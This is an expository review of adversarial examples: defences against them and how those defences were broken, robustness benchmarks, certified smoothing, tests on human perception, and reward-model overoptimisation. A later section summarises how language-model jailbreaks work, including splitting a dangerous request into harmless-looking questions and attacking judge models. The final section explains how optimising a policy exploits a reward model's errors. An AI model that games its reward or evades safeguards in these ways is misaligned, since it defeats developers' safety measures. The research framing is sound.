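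Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of adversarial ones. With ordinary training, the same design correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images.

The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step FGSM attack and a large perturbation budget, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD.

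The network also has to be large. A simple boundary may separate two groups of images but cut through the small cube of altered images that an L∞ budget allows around each one. A boundary that avoids all the cubes has to bend more. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small network against PGD, it gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make it accurate. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss.

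### The price of training, and a cheap version that can collapse

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculated the compute needed for a common form of adversarial training with ten PGD steps. They measured it in forward passes, each being the work of running the network once on a batch. An ordinary training step takes about three, one to compute the outputs and two for the gradient of the weights. The ten PGD steps take about 20, because each needs a forward pass and a gradient for the pixels. The loss compares the network's outputs on clean and altered images, which adds about seven more, for a total of 27, or nine times the ordinary amount.

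Training with FGSM would avoid most of this computation, and with some precautions it can produce networks that are robust to perturbations of the usual size for CIFAR-10. But it sometimes fails suddenly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, describes a run in which accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the training data. The network still withstood the FGSM attack used in training, so the failure did not show up in the training loss.

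Pan saved the weights every 100 batches to see what happened during such a collapse. Over one of these intervals, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks fell from 0.82 to zero. FGSM was no longer finding harmful changes, so the program was in effect training on clean images.

Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, but the network lost about 70% or more of its robustness. The loss therefore provided almost no signal for undoing the change. To prevent the collapse, Pan regularly checks accuracy under PGD and returns the weights to their running average when accuracy drops. This worked in every run and gave a small CIFAR-10 network a robust accuracy of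 50.45%.

### Why so many defences failed

An attack that follows a gradient can fail because the network is robust or because the gradient is useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had reported robustness to white-box attacks, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven appeared robust because of obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence deprives an attacker of a useful gradient. The paper describes three ways this happens and a way round each.

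- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because part of the defence has no usable slope. A defence might, for example, clean up the image with a program that makes abrupt changes before the network classifies it. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can run the program normally but pretend, when computing the gradient, that it left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps.
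- *Stochastic gradients* occur when a defence alters the image or the network at random. A gradient computed for one random draw may not work for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* occur when a defence runs a long loop of calculations on the image first. The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control on its way back through the loop. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

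Athalye and colleagues used these methods to break six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Robust accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, not counting any adversarial training their designers had added. It fell to 55% for the seventh, which the team tested on handwritten digits. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' network, kept an accuracy of 47%, close to the figure they had reported.

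Some test results are warning signs of a useless gradient. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attacker who knows the weights should do better than one who doesn't. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. With no limit on the change, an attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the picture entirely. If any of these expectations fails, the attack is probably not working properly, and its failure is weak evidence that the defence works.

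Despite this advice, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing, observed that other researchers soon found errors or gaps in the evaluations of most proposed defences. Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted such tests. They concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

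### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A fixed test can still catch many mistakes and make results comparable. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different loss functions. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every model, so researchers cannot choose, even by accident, ones that make their defence look stronger than it is.

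*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that AutoAttack was first tested on more than 50 defended models and often showed that their published robustness figures were more than ten percentage points too high.

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. A stronger attack has changed the ranking for CIFAR-100, a data set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. A model that uses MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a network after adversarial training, scored 44.78% under AutoAttack. An attack that used an approximate gradient for the added operation reduced this to 42.25%, so the model is now second, behind one with 42.66%.

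### A recent case: Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024, a new defence appeared to match the best results without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took inspiration from human vision, in which the eyes constantly make small movements and see the same object at different levels of sharpness. Their defence has three parts:

1. The program makes copies of the image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels. It adds random noise, small shifts and colour changes to each and gives all of them to the network at once.
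2. Several layers inside the network make their own predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes the final layer mistake a dog for a car, earlier layers often still respond as they would to a dog.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. For each class, it uses one of the remaining scores below the top, such as the third highest. A single layer that is confidently wrong therefore cannot decide the result.

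"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported robust accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adding some adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, both records at the time. Images changed to raise the model's score for a class often looked like that class to people, which does not happen with ordinary networks. The paper presented this as further evidence that the defence was robust.

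Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code and retested it. They plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, which a gradient search could not follow. They also rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found this example only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness.

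Their own attack used only known methods. The most effective change was to compute the perturbation on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax, then apply it to the real defence. They also averaged gradients over many random draws of the noise.

| Attack by Zhang and colleagues, budget 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
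| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second strong attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The figures come from only 100 test images per data set, so they could be off by several percentage points, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The test does not cover the versions with the highest claimed accuracies, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them. Those accuracies were measured with AutoAttack, which overstated the robustness of the public CIFAR-10 version by about 50 points.

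The first version of this re-evaluation ran several attacks in a row and mistakenly measured the budget afresh from the result of each, so the total change could far exceed the limit. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, discovered the mistake and showed that some changes had reached 160/255, twenty times the budget. Fort argued that the defence keeps some robustness when the attack respects the limit. This is true, since the defence scores 11% where an ordinary network would score about 0%, but the original paper claimed far more. Zhang and colleagues thanked Fort for finding the error and now recommend saving the altered images to a file and checking them with a separate program.

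They also rejected the argument that a network must be robust if its gradients make sense to people. Robust networks tend to have such gradients, but networks that aren't robust can have them too.

### How robust the best models are now

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 defended models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The table below lists the most robust model for each data set and budget, along with the most accurate ordinary model. It also shows how many percentage points less accurate defended models are, on average, than an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

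| Data set and budget | Clean accuracy of most robust model | Its robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary model | Average loss for a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

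The most robust CIFAR-10 model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes on clean images as the best ordinary model, and an attacker can still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it normally gets right. All 186 models are less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model for the same data set.

This comparison exaggerates how much defences reduce clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have a better design than the defended ones. The last column instead compares models of the same design, although for about half the models Bunzel had to use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the same one. Two defended models were about 0.4 points more accurate than their ordinary counterparts. Defences therefore usually reduce clean accuracy, but the loss may not be inevitable.

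All four leading models use MeanSparse. A stronger attack lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 2.5 points, so the other three figures may also be somewhat too high.

Progress appears to have stalled. Bunzel found no model on RobustBench from after 2024. Researchers may have better models they have not submitted, but the public record has stood for about two years while other AI capabilities have advanced rapidly.

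### Would larger models solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out how much robustness more computing power could buy. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, which other AI models had generated to resemble CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images:

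L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

For artificial images as good as real ones, the fitted values were A = 6.69, B = 9.89, α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Poorer images raise the floor, E. The first two terms shrink slowly as the network and the data set grow. Increasing both parameters and images tenfold takes about 100 times as much computation but removes only about 42% of the loss above the floor.

To convert loss into robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

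accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

With unlimited parameters and data, the loss falls to 0.48 and the accuracy reaches 90%. Approaching this limit would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the study's best model.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to show that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Using the same amount of computation as the previous record-holder, they trained a network that had less than a third of the parameters and was about one point more robust. Their best model had 366 million parameters and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record in 2024.

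The ceiling is less certain because it comes from extrapolating the formula far beyond the models used to fit it. It also assumes the same training method and a single family of network designs, so a better method could have a different ceiling.

Part of the ceiling may come from the test rather than the networks. AutoAttack fooled the best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the research team labelled the altered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, so these images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

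Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The model therefore still fails on many images that people can recognise, and invalid images explain only a little over a quarter of its errors. The 90% ceiling is close to the 90% human accuracy, which is suggestive but may be a coincidence. The human figure comes from three people who knew the project, and AutoAttack made the images to fool the network rather than people.

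Later evidence on whether scale improves robustness is mixed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of its attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. That average covers random perturbations, shapes placed over the picture, and collections of corrupted or unusual images. The result suggests that larger models classify difficult images more accurately, but not that they withstand a search for the image most likely to fool them.

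*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation adversarial training needed to bring the success rate of a strong attack below 10% in language models that classify text, for example as spam. For the spam task, this grew roughly as the model's size to the power of 0.55 to 0.66, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. The computation for the model's original training grew in proportion to its size, so the defence required a smaller fraction of that computation in larger models. No model of any size reached the target after training against a weaker attack that tries random pieces of text. Mądry and colleagues had found the same with FGSM on images. The trend applies only to one attack of fixed strength, so defending against a longer search might require more training.

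### Guarantees from random noise

All the robust accuracies above could fall if someone finds a better attack. Certified defences avoid this with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The best known is randomised smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) put into its standard form.

The method can use any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every value, classifies all the copies, and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common class, A, and pB the probability of the runner-up, B. The combined answer then stays the same for every change to the original image with an L2 length below

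R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in the calculations on errors in noise.

The formula follows from working out the worst possible classifier. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The probability of class A falls furthest, to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), if the boundary of A is flat and at right angles to the movement. In the same way, the probability of B can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). These two limits are equal when r = R, so A stays ahead at any shorter distance.

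Suppose that σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33, so

R = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16

This is more than twice the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, and the guarantee holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet.

The program can't know pA exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from a sample, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label and the user accepts a 0.1% chance of error, the limit is about 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. Doubling that radius with the same noise would take more than 16 million copies, even if they all received the same label. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise, so accuracy tends to fall. At σ = 0.5, the typical noise in a pixel value is half the full brightness range.

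A certificate guarantees only that the network's answer will not change, so a wrong answer can have a certificate too. The guarantee holds only for changes up to a fixed L2 length, called the radius. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.16 spread evenly over every value in the image allows a change of about five brightness steps per value, less than the usual L∞ budget of eight. On a typical ImageNet picture, it allows less than one step. A sticker, a rotation or a different camera angle can easily exceed the radius while leaving the object recognisable.

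Other kinds of noise can give guarantees against other kinds of change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalises the method and applies it to attackers who change the labels in the training data. Each guarantee requires someone to state in advance what the attacker can change.

### Attacks outside the budget

Adversarial training has the same limitation and offers no guarantee. Mądry and colleagues' networks were at least as accurate against attacks with smaller budgets as against attacks with the training budget. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget exceeded the 0.3 used in training. Some drop is unavoidable, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture plain grey, but the network began to fail well below that budget.

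Athalye and colleagues judged Mądry and colleagues' defence otherwise sound, but noted that training only on L∞ adversarial examples gives limited robustness under other norms.

*Auto-ART* describes a broader test called MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Against the worst of these, the models did worse than random guessing. This result depends on the maximum attack strength used, but it shows that a good score against one attack can be a poor predictor of performance against others. *Auto-ART* also describes a proposal to judge defences by how well they adapt to new types of attack, not only by how well they resist known ones.

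### Lessons from a decade of defences

Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break many of these defences, told AI alignment researchers in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that over 9,000 papers in ten years had made very limited progress on a problem that a five-year-old can solve. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was rising steadily enough in 2020 to expect about 90% by the time of the talk, but it then levelled off.

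Carlini's example of a failed defence came from a leading computer security conference. The model was 92% accurate on unaltered images, and its designers' own attack raised this to 100% on part of the test data. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one was clearly moving the images in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction along the gradient, and accuracy fell to 5%.

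Carlini argued that image classifiers should be the easy case, because any network that people can train with gradients can also be attacked with them. Carlini could therefore check a new image defence in about two days, but thought that nobody knew how to do the same for a language model. Carlini advised alignment researchers to avoid problems that would require solving adversarial examples first.

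According to the talk, attackers are also worth considering where there are none, because a system that a determined attacker cannot cause to fail is very unlikely to fail by chance.

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops the comparison with language models. Carlini co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support for the talk. The paper argues that the newer problems are harder in three respects.

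Attacks on chatbots are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong label. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce content its developers tried to prevent, succeeds if the answer is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. There is also no natural limit on how much an attacker may change the prompt, because the chatbot should refuse to help with a bomb however someone words the request. Some attackers can also retrain the model, which would make no sense as an attack on an image classifier.

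Adversarial problems are harder to solve in language models than in image networks, because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount. This makes gradients much less useful for finding attacks. Rando and colleagues report that people still found better jailbreaks than automatic methods did. Without a reliable way to generate the worst inputs, developers mostly train against attacks they already know.

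Evaluation is also harder. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. If a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, it may score almost perfectly without stopping the attacks that both miss. Tests must also measure helpfulness, because a chatbot could pass a safety test by refusing every request. Companies change their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

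Rando and colleagues discuss several reasons for more optimism. Developers may need only to prevent certain outputs, which sounds easier than labelling every picture correctly, but an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. Newer models also appear harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be real progress on typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the worst ones. Answering a question after the talk, Carlini added that text has far fewer dimensions than images, which might make defence easier even if nobody can verify it.

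Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand robustness work on small, precisely defined problems, such as jailbreaks that may add only a fixed number of words to a prompt. For images, the L∞ budget provided such a definition, so other researchers could show that a defence had failed.

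## Whether human vision has the same weakness

The definition of an adversarial example depends on a person still giving the original answer, which raises the question of whether small, well-chosen changes can mislead people too. Researchers can't run backpropagation through a brain, so they compute perturbations on neural networks and test whether these have the same effect on people. If they don't, people may be robust to such changes, or the network may be a poor substitute for human vision.

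### Brief viewing

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed altered pictures to 38 people. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring of the eye. Participants saw a picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, then a series of high-contrast noise patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255 (the L∞ norm), eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, so the changes were visible.

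Any visible change might make a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same perturbations turned upside down, which kept their size but removed nearly all their effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the perturbations the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the difference as 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), a medium effect (d = 0.66). In another condition, both options were wrong. For example, participants had to call an airplane a cat or a dog after the researchers had altered it towards "dog" with a budget of 40/255. They chose the targeted class more often than chance, which a loss of picture quality would not explain.

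With no time limit, people generally still gave the original answer. A brief glimpse leaves little time for the brain's feedback connections to act, so these connections, which the networks lacked, may protect people. Elsayed and colleagues also considered a less reassuring explanation, that people remain vulnerable at any viewing time but perturbations made with feedforward networks no longer transfer to them when they look for longer.

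### Unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they liked. Each of their three main experiments had about 390 participants. On each trial, participants saw two altered versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

In the most informative version, neither picture showed the class in question. For example, one copy of an omelette picture might be altered towards "cat" and another towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, people chose which looked more like a cat, and in others, which looked more like a truck. Their choices shifted with the question, so they were not just picking the clearer or more distorted picture.

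The perturbations shifted people's choices only slightly. In forced comparisons at a perturbation budget of 2/255, people made the choice that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to make the perturbations made that choice 85.3% of the time. The human effect size at this budget was about 0.2 in all three experiments, and the effect grew with the budget. When people only had to say what one picture showed, they made few errors even at 16/255.

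Forced-choice experiments need controls because people can guess well from very little information. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could reliably anticipate the labels that machines gave to a wide range of adversarial images. But in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement between people and networks was weak, and fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

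### Perceptual wormholes

Perturbations computed with robust networks had far larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three versions adversarially trained against perturbations with L2 norms of up to 1, 3 and 10. They used projected gradient descent on each network to alter photographs of animals, focusing on perturbations with L2 norms of up to 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs (130).

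The participants were 119 people recruited online. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no noise pattern afterwards, and chose among nine categories such as dog, bird and crab. Random changes with a length of 30 did not affect their judgements, and changes computed with the ordinary network had very little effect. Changes of the same length computed with the network trained at a budget of 3 made people choose a different category from the original about 90% of the time.

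Gaziv and colleagues could also choose which category people would see instead. With targeted changes of length 30, people reported the chosen category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same size limit, did not work. The method also worked on pictures from the internet, with a success rate of 55%. They call these short routes between categories "wormholes". Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on a very short glimpse.

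The network given robust training at a budget of 1 was much less effective at changing human judgements, and training at 10 gave no improvement over 3. People were still harder to influence than networks. Gaziv and colleagues needed changes about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as they disrupted those of a second network trained in the same way.

A change of length 30 is small compared with the distance between photographs, but not by the standards of attacks on networks. Spread evenly, it moves every pixel value by about 20 brightness steps, five times the usual ImageNet limit. Concentrated in one place, it could shift every value in a patch of about 58 × 58 pixels by 30% of the brightness range. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites a demonstration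 that a change of length above 20 is enough to fool people by pasting in an object, with no model needed. The existence of such changes is therefore less surprising than how reliably a network can find them from so many starting pictures.

Many of these pictures are also not strictly adversarial examples, because most people now see the new category too. Elsayed and colleagues could call their participants mistaken because people with more time gave the original answer. They noted that showing that people err without a time limit will require a better standard of truth than human labels.

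### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

Guo and colleagues looked for the weakness in a macaque by recording from 21 sites in its inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. Each site typically picks up several neurons. After each day's recording, they refitted a robust network to predict the responses, used it to compute new perturbations, and showed the monkey the perturbed images the next day. Over six days of this, the changes in neural response at the smallest perturbation budget grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

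The researchers measured sensitivity as the largest change in a site's response within the budget, divided by how much the response normally varies between pictures. Units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The comparison favours the monkey, because the researchers could attack the networks directly but had only an approximate model of the brain. At one site, a change of length 2.5 made pictures from its least preferred category produce as strong a response as pictures from its most preferred category.

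People barely notice changes that affect these neurons. When 50 people judged whether two briefly shown pictures were identical, they detected perturbations of length 1 with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Changing a picture so that one neuron responds very differently does not necessarily change what the animal sees, because no single neuron determines that. Suppose a later brain area averages the responses of 1,000 neurons. Shifting one neuron's response by four times its normal variation moves the average by only 0.004 of that variation. To change what the animal sees, an attacker would need a small change to the picture that shifts the responses of many neurons in a coordinated direction. This is possible for an artificial network and may be possible for a brain, but an attack on a single neural site does not test it.

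Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) showed in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* that such changes can be selective. In one experiment with seven neural sites, they raised the activity of a chosen site by 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations, roughly its whole natural range or more, while the other six stayed close to normal. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. The researchers suggest that many patterns of activity in this area may correspond to the same perception, but they did not test what the monkeys perceived.

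### Shape and texture

People and networks also rely on different cues to recognize objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

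The networks' reliance on texture came at least partly from their training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It also handled noise and most other distortions better, though not blur. These distortions were not chosen to fool the network, so they did not test its resistance to adversarial examples.

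Larger models have come closer to human vision without training on repainted images. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their model matched the human balance between shape and texture better than any earlier one. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a different approach, in which a ResNet-50's training imitated the development of human vision. The model reached a near-human preference for shape, stronger than that of any other model in the comparison, including large vision-language models.

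Recent work casts doubt on the test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted images did. The networks had not changed, so a higher score need not mean that a network has learned more about shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that people often cannot identify the textures in these pictures, so they may choose the shape partly for that reason. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. In a new set of clearer images, the scores were 0.98 and 0.80. The early gap between people and networks is too large to dismiss, but small differences between recent models on the old test mean little.

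### How far robust training brings networks towards people

The wormhole experiments suggest that robust training moves a network's class boundaries towards human ones, because changes that carry a picture across the network's boundary often carry it across ours too. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the boundaries match by searching for disagreements.

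Researchers took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two of the classifiers to give confident but different answers. Sixty people then chose between the two answers with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures made to make them disagree with another model.

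These figures look worse for the networks than they are, because every human answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average had to be 50%. But if one classifier had drawn its category boundaries where people do, people would have agreed with it in most of its disagreements with the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated this, the human-like classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. In the real experiment, none of the four classifiers stood out, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

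A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers did not agree with people noticeably more often. Similarly, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that nine adversarially trained networks resembled one another but corresponded poorly to the visual cortex of macaques.

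These results are compatible with the wormholes. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer only in a small region around each training image, and Reznik and colleagues searched well outside those regions for pictures on which robust networks disagree. The training norm may also matter, because their classifiers were trained against L∞ changes, and Gaziv and colleagues had found such networks much less effective at steering human judgements than networks trained against L2 changes. Robust training brings networks closer to people, but a search can still find many pictures on which networks and people differ.

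### Whether human values have adversarial inputs

Human vision, the standard by which these networks are judged, is also sensitive to certain small changes. Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, has suggested that human values have the same weakness. Evolution and experience shaped our judgements of good and bad in a limited range of situations. Dai worries that our values may make sense only in a small region of possible situations, with unreliable judgements all around it. Possible examples are charities that appeal to donors without helping anyone, and arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

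One objection is that a value system cannot be wrong by its own standard. An image classifier errs when its labels differ from people's, but if a person's values are themselves the standard, there seems to be nothing for them to differ from. Someone facing a completely alien situation might also be indifferent rather than hold a random preference.

Dai replies that some of our values are less arbitrary than others. A value that someone has learned from familiar situations, or can support with careful reasoning, has a better claim to be their real value than one caused by a cosmic ray striking their brain. A random reaction to a strange situation is more like the value caused by the cosmic ray, so treating it as the person's real value and maximising it would be a mistake. Dai accepts that people may be unable to judge a very alien situation at all, because they cannot form a mental model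 of it. But the processes that build mental models may have adversarial inputs too.

The brief-viewing experiments show how such a reply can work without an outside standard. Someone who mistakes a spider for a snake in a 63-millisecond glimpse is wrong by their own judgement a few seconds later. A person can likewise reject their earlier value judgement after learning more or thinking longer. This answers the objection if the later judgement is more trustworthy, but not if whatever distorted the first judgement also distorted the later one.

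People can reason explicitly, which may let them notice when a quick reaction is unreliable. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from those humans evolved in. Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but points out that both can fail in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning. Dai also doubts that this check would withstand a powerful search for inputs that defeat it.

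No experiment described here measured values, and the results on vision support Dai's suggestion only indirectly. People resisted most small perturbations, and the large effects came from changes that often gave the picture new visible content. But if Dai is right, asking people for more labels would not be enough to make a learned objective safe. A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes this point about adversarial training. A slightly altered picture can keep its original label, but for a strange new situation the program would have to ask people, who might be wrong in exactly the cases that the search selects.

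## Learned reward models under optimisation

Training a system to raise a reward model's score is also a search for the reward model's errors, even if nobody intends an attack. Unless developers add a limit, the system's outputs can move away from the reward model's training data for as long as the score keeps rising, as the fooling images did.

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model r learns from people's comparisons to score answers so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

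1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A one-point lead corresponds to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Developers then train a policy, the model that writes the answers, to get high scores. If the policy writes an answer that the reward model overrates, training makes similar answers more likely, just as it would if the answer were good.

### Choosing the best of many

Selection alone makes a score misleading, even if the reward model has no systematic fault. Suppose each answer has a true value V and the reward model adds an error X, so the score is U = V + X. V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

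The largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers is 3.24 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner scores about 3.24 × √2, or 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for dividing this between value and error. With both averages at zero, it is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The two variances are equal here, so about 2.3 of the winner's score is real value and about 2.3 is error. A randomly chosen answer has zero error on average, but the winner's error is positive on average because answers with large positive errors are more likely to win.

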